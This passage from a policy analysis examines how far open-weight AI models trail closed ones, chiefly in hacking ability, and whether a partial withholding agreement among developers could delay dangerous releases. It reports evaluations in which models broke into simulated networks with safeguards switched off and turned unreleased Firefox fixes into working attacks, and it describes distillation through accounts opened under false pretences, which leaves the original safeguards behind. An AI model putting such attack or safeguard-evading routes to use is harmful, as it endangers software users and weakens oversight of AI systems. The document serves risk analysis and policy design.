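The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in the summer. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer such simulations, and a model can stall in one through poor planning as well as poor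 hacking. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models have a longer lag on the private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, which may make their models look stronger than they are.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
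|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

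Open models could soon fall further behind in hacking. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off their safeguards for the test. Nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to do the same.

### How much delay a partial agreement could buy

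Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. Without an agreement, the public would get an open version *m* days later from a developer that would have joined, or *o* days later from an outsider, whichever came first. With the agreement, the public has to wait for the outsider. The added delay is therefore

max(0, *o* − *m*).

When they published their weights, Moonshot was 64 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon was 175 days behind. If Moonshot is the outsider and Amazon is the member, *o* is 64 and *m* is 175, so the agreement adds nothing. American developers would be withholding models weaker than the Moonshot models that people could already download.

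The agreement would add a longer delay if a member would otherwise publish its best model as soon as it finished it, because *m* would then be zero and the delay would equal *o*. Judging by the two Kimi releases, that would be two to three months for general ability. For hacking, it would be six to seven months if Zhipu remained the strongest outsider. These are upper limits, since even Meta kept its best model closed in 2026.

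A delay of a few months can still help against hacking, though it would help much less against a biological virus. According to Anthropic, the trusted partners who received Mythos early found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. But the delay helps only if users install the fixes in time. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

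### How distillation shortens the delay

A developer outside the agreements can catch up faster by distilling a closed model. Withholding weights does not prevent this, because distillation requires only the model's answers, which the developer can collect through accounts opened under false pretences. Just Security adds that the original model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to the copy.

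Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable in developing K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. If Moonshot did use Fable 5, it had little time to do so. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released on about 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and US export controls took Fable offline for 18 days that summer. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but they can hardly account for the whole model.

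Developers can delay distillation by restricting access to a new model. Suppose a company offers a model only to trusted partners for three months, and a rival needs another three months after general release to distil it and publish an open copy. The open copy then appears after six months. But if a second company starts selling an equivalent model after one month, the rival can distil that model instead and publish after four months. A withholding agreement would therefore last longer if its members also coordinated their early access, but this would restrict output more plainly and increase the antitrust risk.

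### Ways to widen the membership

A narrow limit on biological weapons would probably be the easiest for Chinese developers to accept. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about losing control of AI to get little support in China, and think that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. Official attitudes may be shifting, since Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to both loss of control and biological risks. Moonshot would also lose fewer customers under a biological limit than under a limit on hacking.

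Reciprocal clauses could address part of the distrust. The agreement might take effect only when every developer with an open model less than six months behind the best closed models had signed. On 3 December that group would have included at least Moonshot and Amazon. Each danger would need its own list of required signatories, rather than one list based on a general ranking, because Zhipu led in hacking while Moonshot led overall.

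In return, the closed developers could also pay for a shared testing laboratory in a third country, which would address the complaint that Chinese companies lack the computing power for safety tests. They could not offer removal from US export-control lists, which the Chinese side asked for most often, because only the US government can do that.

That makes talks between governments hard to avoid. The United States and China started an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, and their presidents met in September. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that no single American institution is responsible for evaluating models, deciding on releases or negotiating with China, and that China has a similar problem. But several people at the Shanghai conference suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety tests along the lines of the International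 Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin and colleagues also cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced the danger of collisions between the American and Soviet navies while they remained adversaries. A modern counterpart could begin with tests that both countries recognise and let each government decide what to do with a model that fails.

Beijing could then require every Chinese developer to withhold such a model, so Moonshot would not have to worry that DeepSeek or Zhipu would take its users by publishing first.
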